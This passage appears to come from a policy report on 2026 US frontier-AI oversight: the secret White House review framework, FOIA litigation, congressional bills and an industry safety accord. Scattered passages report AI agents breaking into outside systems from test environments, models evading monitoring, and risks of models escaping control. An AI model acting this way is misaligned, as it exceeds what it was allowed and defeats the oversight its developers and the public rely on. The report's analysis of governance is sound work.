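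Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made much the same distinction, telling Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government has made this distinction before. In 2017 the White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use. The charter lists who takes part and what they must consider, while decisions about particular flaws can remain classified. That process is at least as sensitive as a procedure for submitting AI models, and the NSA has a central role in both.

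The claim that the document was still evolving is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that it "was complete by the deadline". Officials may have meant that they had finished a first version and expected to revise it. They might also have worried that companies would treat provisional terms as fixed, or that every change would prompt more lobbying. But agencies often publish drafts, and NIST regularly asks for public comment on its own. Officials could have dated the first page to warn readers that the text might change. Outside comments are also most useful while officials can still correct mistakes.

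Forlini also suggested that the administration may not have wanted advice from outside researchers, but had no evidence for this. Forlini quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and wrote that "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology. McGuire's objection is strongest against rules that are both secret and voluntary. If a voluntary scheme is public, customers and reporters can shame a company that ignores it. A secret rule can still work if officials can punish those who break it. The framework has no known penalties, and the public can't tell whether a company is following it.

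Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules on advanced AI, compared the framework to banking regulation. The group argued that outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation, and customers need to know that their bank meets strong standards. The comparison is imperfect because bank rules are compulsory and the framework is voluntary. But bank regulation does resemble the arrangement Chilson wants, since the rules are public while examiners' reports on individual banks are usually confidential.

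Semafor's Reed Albergotti gave the most sympathetic reading of the secrecy. He thought the government had very little to hide. He conceded that nobody would accept secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars, but he compared AI safety to aviation in the 1920s, when people could already fly but needed decades more work to make flying safe. In his view, nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and private companies know more about the subject than officials do. He thought the framework's real use would be to give the government an early look at what new models can do, which could help it attack and defend computer networks. He thought officials would want to keep that private anyway.

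Albergotti guesses that the document contains little, which fits what Axios heard in September: companies still had basic questions about the procedure. If so, publishing it would do little harm. The intelligence value that Albergotti describes lies in the test results and access to the models, so it is a reason to protect those, but not the instructions for applying.

### Companies outside the room

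OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on the July draft, and the White House official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies. But a month after the meeting, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that only a few people had seen the document and that officials had generally left out smaller and open-source companies.

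Before the meeting, Semafor pointed out that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. For example, a start-up with a closed model approaching the frontier can read the order, but it cannot learn from any public document whether it must hand over the model's weights or who would pay if they leaked.

Axios reported a limit on employees' access, and its effect could depend heavily on the wording. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan thought it might, a large developer with several models could probably work around it for a month, but a start-up with one model might have to stop most of its engineering. Unlike the companies at the meeting, the start-up could not read the wording in context.

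The start-up could call ONCD and ask. It could also make an educated guess based on the evaluations already under way, which Semafor expected the framework to resemble. That would be easier for a company such as xAI, which already had a testing agreement with CAISI, than for a newcomer with no such experience. Some in the industry feared that companies without a briefing would stay out. If one of those companies then built a dangerous model, the framework would have failed in its purpose.

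The secrecy directly affects few companies for now, because most have no model that the framework covers. The companies with the most to lose are those close enough to the frontier to need the rules but not important enough to be invited. Their number could grow as more developers build models with the abilities that worried officials in the spring.

Smaller and open-source laboratories worried more broadly, Nolan reported, that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked government-approved. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, or what would happen if they did. Some people argued that exclusion could therefore hurt these companies, even though it spares them the review. No report yet shows that customers have chosen a model for this reason, and no company is known to have advertised a review under the framework as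 a mark of quality. But keeping the procedure secret makes the problem worse, because customers can't find out what the government's experts checked.

In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy favored the big companies, which had read the rules, over competitors that had not. There is little evidence that the big companies used their position to disadvantage others. The only company edit that the press has described, which protected A/B tests from government interference, would help a small developer just as much as a large one. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies' other edits were equally harmless.

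Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had a different worry, that officials would have too much discretion. He told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach, and called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". Many of the small laboratories instead feared their larger rivals. Publishing the framework would help with both concerns, because favouritism is easier to spot when everyone can read the procedure.

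### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

An agency normally has 20 working days to respond to a Freedom of Information Act request. It may withhold material under nine exemptions, including those for classified information, trade secrets and some internal deliberations. If the agency refuses or misses its deadline, the requester can sue.

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, filed a request for the framework within a day or so of the meeting. He told Mitchell that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege", the president's right to keep certain communications confidential. He added, "Final agency decisions like this are textbook public records."

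The first part of Hammond's argument goes too far, because agencies can sometimes invoke the president's privilege to withhold documents that reflect advice to the president or discussions among close White House advisers. The second part is stronger, because the act protects drafts and internal advice much more than finished decisions. The official's word "complete" therefore helps Hammond. If the agencies argued that the document was still evolving and so was only a draft, they would have to explain why the White House had announced that it was finished.

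A 2013 ruling also supports him. President Barack Obama had circulated an unclassified directive on global development within the government without publishing it, and the State Department refused to release it, citing the president's privilege. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*, a federal judge in Washington ordered its release. The decision doesn't bind other judges, and the government could argue that a document it showed to a few companies is different from one it distributed widely among its own agencies. But the ruling suggests that officials can't always keep an unclassified policy private just because the White House wants to. No report describes a reply to Hammond's request.

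### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that says it works to keep the United States from becoming more authoritarian, made a broader attempt on August 7. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026), addressed to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, asks for the complete text of the framework and for records identifying the participating companies and the framework's legal authority. It asks for the same three kinds of record about Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that the order created and the White House launched on July 14. The group sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

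The group asked for expedited processing, which moves an urgent request ahead of others. Agencies have ten days to decide whether to grant it. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources to search, locate, and review the records". The framework itself should have been easy to find, since ONCD had hosted a meeting about it less than two weeks earlier, but records about participants and legal authority could take longer to collect. BIS and the Treasury did not answer in time. OSTP said the group had sent its request to the wrong place, so the group sent it again on August 25.

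On September 1, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Its *Complaint* (2026) claims that the agencies failed to expedite the requests and failed to produce the records. It calls the government's handling of frontier models a "secret de facto regulatory regime", though the White House would answer that the framework is voluntary. The complaint seeks only the procedure, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, and does not ask for classified information, the benchmark or the threshold. The group did not sue the NSA or the Department of Homeland Security, though the order gave both a part in designing the framework.

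The group also wanted a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is decided. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) proposed that the agencies finish searching by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30, with a list of anything they withheld and the reasons. The memorandum concedes that such orders are uncommon in these cases. But judges in the same court have granted them when records would soon lose their value, including records about the census before the count closed and about an impeachment before the trial ended.

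To show urgency, Protect Democracy gave three main reasons:

- Gold Eagle depends on legal protections for companies that share information about security flaws, and those protections were due to expire on September 30;
- developers release new models every few weeks, so each release could go through the review before anyone outside could examine the rules;
- other people had to make decisions without the framework, including California legislators working on AI standards, investors, and researchers studying the Hugging Face breach.

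The first reason involves a definite date, as in the census and impeachment cases, but it mostly concerns the clearinghouse. The Senate had passed a bill to extend the protections to December 11, and according to the memorandum, the House would probably accept it, which would make September 30 less of a deadline. The complaint acknowledges that the urgency over the framework does not depend on a single date. A judge could therefore see a stronger case for rushing the Gold Eagle records than the framework, although the framework should be easier to find because it is a single finished document.

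The group also filed some of its claims too early. By its own count, the ordinary 20-day deadline for ONCD, BIS and the Treasury ran until September 4, three days after it sued, so its claim that those agencies had failed to produce records was premature. Its claim about expedited processing was not premature for those three agencies, but OSTP still had a few days left to decide whether to expedite.

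The day after the filing, Protect Democracy's page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), listed only the group's own court papers. There is no known report since then of a ruling or of any agency handing over the framework. If the group wins, the agencies could still remove passages that are exempt from disclosure. Companies might object to releasing their names or the terms they negotiated, and the government could withhold details of how it protects the models.

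### The coalition letter

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the letter, which also went to Lutnick, Cairncross, Kratsios and the leaders of both parties in Congress. The signatories include the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, as well as Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Center for American Progress. Rocco rightly calls the coalition cross-ideological in the organisers' press release, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*, although groups on the left and consumer and civil liberties organisations outnumber the conservative ones.

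The signatories disagree about what the government should do with AI. Thierer's institute fears a licensing system, while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants rules that the government can enforce. They could sign the same letter because it asks only for disclosure. The letter says that officials may have to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but must disclose its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". This is close to Chilson's position and to what Protect Democracy wants from the court.

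The letter argues that sharing the document only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the officials who oversee it. It also says that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own rules, a demand several lawmakers had already made. The letter says the framework gives the government power to deny the public access to a model. The order contains no such power, though officials had used export controls to block public access to a model in June.

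No leading AI developer signed. The companies that had seen the document had little reason to antagonise the White House by asking it to share the text with their competitors, and those that hadn't seen it may have hoped for an invitation.

### Whether the text has come out

The framework was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it the day after the letter, and no part of the text is known to have been released or leaked as of early December 2026. By contrast, Politico and Gizmodo obtained the full draft of the order within days of the companies' briefing in May.

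The August ban on photographing the document probably made it harder to leak. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had sent back edits to the July draft, so copies of that version may still exist inside the companies. Anyone who leaked one would risk damaging their company's relations with the officials reviewing its next model.

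## Congressional Democrats' response and the case for a statute

On August 3, 2026, the day before the White House meeting, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides who may use advanced AI models. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Chris Coons of Delaware, Mark Kelly of Arizona, Adam Schiff of California and Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and to Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles, Kratsios and Cairncross. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They did not write to the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security, although the order had given the NSA and CISA leading roles in designing the framework.

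### The senators' argument

In the letter, published by the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), the senators faulted the administration for doing too little about some dangers, such as the Hugging Face breach, and too much about others, as in the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* described the senators as accusing the administration of alternating between passivity and overstepping. The senators granted that officials may have had real security concerns in June, but objected that the government had kept its reasons and negotiations private.

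The two complaints are compatible, since a government without settled rules can easily be slow in one case and rash in the next. But the letter is more useful on the second complaint. None of its questions covers how companies should contain models during their own tests or whom they should tell after a breach.

The senators asked:

- what process and standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict;
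- which laws they rely on, and whether they will use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States;
- which agencies and officials make the decisions;
- whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking;
- how a company can present evidence, fix a problem or appeal;
- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk;
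- what authority they have to ask a developer to change a model, and how they record such requests;
- how they will avoid cutting off American customers, allies and foreign employees who pose no danger;
- whether their actions encourage customers to adopt Chinese models.

The question about changing models was pointed because Altman had said in July that OpenAI made "many changes" after talking with the administration about GPT-5.6. There is no public record of which changes officials had requested.

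Much of the letter is about China. The senators argued that customers who cannot predict when Washington will restrict an American model will plan around the uncertainty, and that Chinese models are cheap and easy to deploy. As evidence, they noted that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on the Commerce Department's Entity List roughly doubled after the June suspension, and that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate a break-in at the company.

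Neither example is strong evidence. The letter doesn't name the laboratory, and its shares could have risen for other reasons. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 that month. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because of American models' safeguards, not because of government restrictions. The senators suggested that American companies might be making their models too cautious under government pressure. The overcautious classifier that Anthropic added before Lutnick lifted the export controls would have been a better example of that.

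Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the senators had missed the main reasons companies choose Chinese models. He told Gioino that the models cost less and that engineers can adapt downloaded weights to a particular task. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. Bresnick agreed that the administration's unpredictability made matters worse, but pointed out that China is unpredictable too. If Beijing stopped foreigners from getting the newest Chinese models, a company that had built its software around earlier ones would be left with versions that no longer improved.

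The senators wanted Congress to settle the matter with a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework". Predictable rules would help even if Bresnick is right about why customers buy Chinese models, because American developers also need to know what might get a product withdrawn.

### The wait for an answer

None of the offices that received the letter immediately answered CyberScoop's request for comment. The 30-day deadline passed in early September, and no reply is publicly known. Officials may have answered privately, though the senators had asked for a public response.

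Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported on October 6 that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials about the industry's influence on the framework. One appears to be Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, whose photograph accompanies the story. In June, Warren had asked that the Senate Banking Committee question Bessent and Lutnick about AI oversight (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

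The subject was fair to raise because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all edited the July draft, and senators could not check most of those edits without seeing the text.

### Republican concerns

A week later, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell of Washington and Republican senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs a new White House task force on AI. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes them as saying that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. That number includes evading monitoring and other unexpected actions, so it is not a count of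 break-ins.

Cantwell and Rounds wanted NIST and CAISSI, the renamed CAISI, to write safety standards faster, and asked the administration to give CAISSI the money and experts to do so. They also wanted CAISSI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test models independently, with qualified private testers adding to the government's capacity. This would give civilian agencies a larger role than the order does and address some of the concern about CAISSI's small staff.

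The two senators were less critical of the administration than the five Democrats had been in August. They could agree that the government had too few testers without agreeing on whether the June suspension was lawful.

### The argument for flexibility

The administration's best argument against a statute, which Cairncross made in August, is that AI changes faster than Congress can legislate. The speed with which OpenAI's models beat Britain's Zero Energy test gives this argument some support, since a law that prescribed a particular test could be obsolete before it was enacted.

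Congress could, however, leave the technical standards to an agency that can revise them, and use the law to decide who does the testing, what a company may appeal and what the public gets to see. The harder trade-off is time, because writing a regulation with public comment usually takes many months, while the order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. The senators object that officials who can change a framework quickly can also do so without warning.

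The White House has supported some legislation. Its spring outline of legislative proposals, quoted by PYMNTS, favoured "industry-led standards". Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council has also worked to have federal law override state AI laws (preemption), according to Axios. Preemption has divided Congress more than testing has.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four more sponsors: Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. Trahan said Americans "deserve confidence that the most powerful models are being developed responsibly".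 Houchin cited the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had admitted two days earlier, as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developers, and those in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
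|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through an outside audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess the company continuously |

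A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might escape its developer's control, carry out an attack without meaningful human oversight, or help someone build a biological or cyber weapon. The verifiers would judge whether a company has reduced such risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. This leaves a lot to the verifiers' judgment, and each developer chooses its own verifier. To protect the verifiers' independence, the Commerce Department would license them and could revoke their licences, and the Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year.

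For most of these rules, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored one requirement for a year would face at most $365 million in penalties, while any company in the top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

The bill would cover several things that the White House framework reportedly does not. It applies to internal use, so it could extend to a prototype that a company never plans to sell. It also has no exemption for open weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. Developers would also have to publish their safety frameworks and a redacted version of each audit.

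The bill does not require the government to test a model before release. The transparency report is due when the model comes out, and outside organisations carry out the assessments. The bill could therefore supplement the NSA's review but would not replace it.

Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the summer's Hugging Face breach to the Commerce Department. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident and, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, does not generally exclude incidents during tests. But it does not define the term, so a company might argue that it still controlled an agent it could shut down.

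The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Congress would receive every order.

The Fable 5 jailbreak would be unlikely to meet that standard if, as Anthropic says, less capable models could do the same work. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, so without clearer wording in the bill, a future Secretary might argue that export controls rested on different grounds.

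The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. A dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would remain outside the law until Congress amended it.

### State laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Its targets are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set conditions on their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and help enforce the federal law.

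An earlier draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for three years. The summary of the July bill gives no end date. Supporters say developers need one national standard instead of fifty. The risk is that states would lose the power to respond to a new danger, and the federal rules might be weak or badly enforced.

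Many Democrats consider the preemption clause unacceptable, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Democratic leaders also resented that Trahan had proposed the bill without going through them. In early October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, partly endorsed the bill.

### Mandatory testing and other proposals

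In September 2025, eight months before Trump signed the order, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to a compulsory version of it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their bill would make the most powerful developers submit models for government testing before selling them. The Energy Department would run the program, and a computing-power threshold would determine who has to take part. A much broader draft from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn includes an AI evaluation program with an "obligation to participate", according to a table of contents from her office.

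| Proposal | Sponsors | Main requirement | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Transparency, audits and outside verification | In House committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley, Blumenthal | Government testing before release | In Senate committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Ability to shut down a model on government order | Introduced in July |
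| Unnamed House bill | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs (both Democrats) | A federal standards agency and an "emergency switch" | Previewed in the autumn |
| Unnamed Senate bill | John Thune (Republican), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Still under negotiation | Far from a deal in October |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar | A ban on building superintelligent AI | Proposed |

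Mandatory testing would remove the advantage a company gains by staying out of a voluntary review. It would also require an agency that can test every covered model without long delays, and the federal government already has too few testers. The idea of an emergency shutdown has support in both parties. Guthrie said in October that he favoured a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A shutdown power would help only if officials knew about the danger in time, and OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were inside Hugging Face.

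Cantwell published a legislative outline that week. It calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts but does not discuss preemption. Trahan introduced a separate bill on liability.

None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but that none had reached a full House vote. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

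### What the developers want

By September, technology executives were calling for regulation with more urgency than Trump or Congress was showing, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But executives who agree on the need for rules may still disagree about what those rules should require.

Anthropic's position on testing is the most demanding, since Amodei called in July for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models. The FRONTIER Act addresses dangers similar to those he named but relies on outside assessors instead of a government test. OpenAI has worked with federal testers but objected in June to making government-approved access permanent. Google has also given officials early access to a model, though this doesn't show whether it wants a law requiring such access.

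The three companies also differed on state laws in 2025. In their March submissions for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI and Google asked for federal action to spare developers a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in June and endorsed California's SB 53 in September, though it also said it would prefer a federal standard. The FRONTIER Act would give OpenAI and Google much of what they wanted then and override a law Anthropic had supported. The companies took these positions before the order and the breaches of 2026, so their views may have changed.

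### The September 16 letter to the Senate

On September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, Thune and Chuck Schumer, setting out their minimum terms for a federal law. This was a week after the coalition letter asking Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed both letters. The September 16 signatories also include Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity signed only the earlier letter.

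This letter asked for much more than disclosure. The signatories wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They wanted mandatory independent audits, because companies decide how much to reveal under their voluntary commitments to openness. They also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

The FRONTIER Act would meet the demand for audits, at least for large developers. It would only partly meet the demand for government standards, since companies would write their own safety frameworks, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department. Its preemption clause conflicts with the demand to preserve state powers. One of the five individuals who signed, New York assemblyman Alex Bores, sponsored the RAISE Act, which the FRONTIER Act would override.

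### The next Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and will take over in January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, where she could call officials to explain the framework even if no bill passes.

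Passing a statute will still take Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Trump can veto what Congress sends him. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote in October that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got "serious about preemption". Beyer and Jacobs dislike the FRONTIER Act because of its preemption clause, which Thierer considers essential.

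## New commitments and institutions, September to December 2026

While bills waited in Congress, the White House and the largest developers added a second voluntary arrangement to the one under Executive Order 14409. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed a short statement on how AI companies should police themselves. Five days later he announced a task force on AI, and by mid-October his staff were planning to bring three senior government AI testers into the White House. These steps left the order in place but made it harder to tell who was running its review.

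### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The press uses two names for the statement. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as does Londono (2026) in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The date and the companies match, so both names almost certainly refer to the same document.

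The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft reportedly attended the August meeting but did not sign. xAI signed, although no report had placed it at that meeting. Unlike the framework, the accord is public. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, and it has one page of text and one of signatures.

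The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
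3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

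The clause about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's breaches. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had by then reported a fourth case of a Claude model getting into an outside organisation's systems from a test environment.

Large banks manage risk in a similar way, with controls in each business, a separate risk department, auditors and a board committee above them. But the auditors of a bank's accounts follow published accounting rules, and auditors of public companies have their own regulator. Neither Duball nor Mascellino mentions a common standard for the AI audits, required qualifications for auditors or a deadline for companies to start. Two companies could therefore both pass very different audits. The companies being audited might eventually write a standard themselves through their regular meetings.

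### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

Trump defended this by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. He expected people to use frontier models for good and said the government would catch those who did not, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. That approach covers criminals who misuse a model but does little about the kind of incident that prompted the accord, in which the companies' own tests went wrong and nobody involved is known to have intended harm.

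A company that broke its promise could still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, has long brought cases against companies that violated their own privacy policies. It could try the same with a published safety commitment, but the commitment would have to be specific enough to show a violation, and "should establish" controls is not very specific. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies.

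Private lawsuits don't depend on the accord. OpenAI faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face breach, according to a WIRED report that Duball cites. The plaintiffs' lawyers rely on a state law against unauthorised computer access. They also cite California's frontier AI law to argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defence. If a court agreed, developers would have a stronger financial reason to contain their tests than the accord gives them. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm from AI would take strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

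The people closest to the accord disagreed about whether it was enough. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". David Sacks, who had fought the May draft of the order, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thought the accord was in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

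On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, according to Duball's summary. The first two of the four layers might have changed little, because OpenAI already had staff who noticed problems. The fourth might have helped, because directors would have received reports from the people running the controls and could have overruled the executives. But the directors would have had to act against a planned release, and the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to intervene if they don't.

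### How the audits differ from the government's review

The accord and the order's review look at different things, and a company could do well in one and badly in the other.

| | Joint Commitment | Review under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | Government officials; the NSA's director decides which models are covered |
| What they check | Whether the company's controls work | How well a model can hack |
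| When | During training and deployment | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Risks covered | Cybersecurity, biological, chemical and alignment risks | Hacking |
| Who learns the result | The board committee | The government |
| Is the text public? | Yes | The order is; the framework is not |

The NSA would designate a model that is exceptionally good at hacking even if an auditor found that the company contains its models well. A weak model from a careless company would fall below the NSA's threshold, but an auditor should still object to the company's practices.

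The accord's main advantage is that its controls apply during training, so unlike the order's review, they would cover a research prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach. But the audits don't give defenders such as hospitals and power companies early access to a model, and the government doesn't learn from them what the next model can do.

Neither Basu nor Mascellino mentions an exemption for open-weight models, and Nvidia, which publishes such models, signed. The controls on training would work equally well for open and closed models, but monitoring during deployment would work less well for open models once people had their own copies.

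### Bessent's plan for an industry-funded overseer

A more demanding form of self-regulation had been under discussion since the summer. In July, while agencies were still writing the framework, the administration considered an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry's help, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. The regulator would have been patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA through fees, and it writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

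Treasury Secretary Bessent helped draw up the plan, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. A summary of the story by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构* (2026), adds that the new body would answer to the SEC and that industry would pay for it. Technology and financial companies would help set its safety standards. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal. Its backers had not settled which evaluations the body would carry out or what the SEC, which has no particular expertise in AI, would do. A White House official said only that the government was weighing several options.

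Anthropic and OpenAI had both complained that month about how officials had intervened in their releases. An overseer with written standards might have been more predictable for them than letters from the Commerce Secretary. Bessent's interest also fits his earlier worry about the banks, which would have had a say in the standards.

That same week Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, which he himself compared to FINRA. He proposed a federally supervised standards body with a committee of independent technical experts to review models. The industry would provide money and computing power, and the body would work with government agencies and the national laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological threats. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all publicly praised the plan. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published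 by the Council on Foreign Relations on July 23, said that industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body, and that its effectiveness would depend on design choices officials were then making.

One of those choices is whether companies would have to join. FINRA's power over brokers comes from Congress, which generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to a registered association. A firm that is expelled therefore generally can't do that business. A developer expelled by an AI overseer set up without a statute could go on selling its models. Courts also want the government to keep real control over a private body with this kind of power. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

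Steele (2026) drew a less encouraging lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He argued that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. His warning applies to Bessent's plan, but more strongly to the accord that followed six days later, which has no public regulator above it as FINRA has the SEC.

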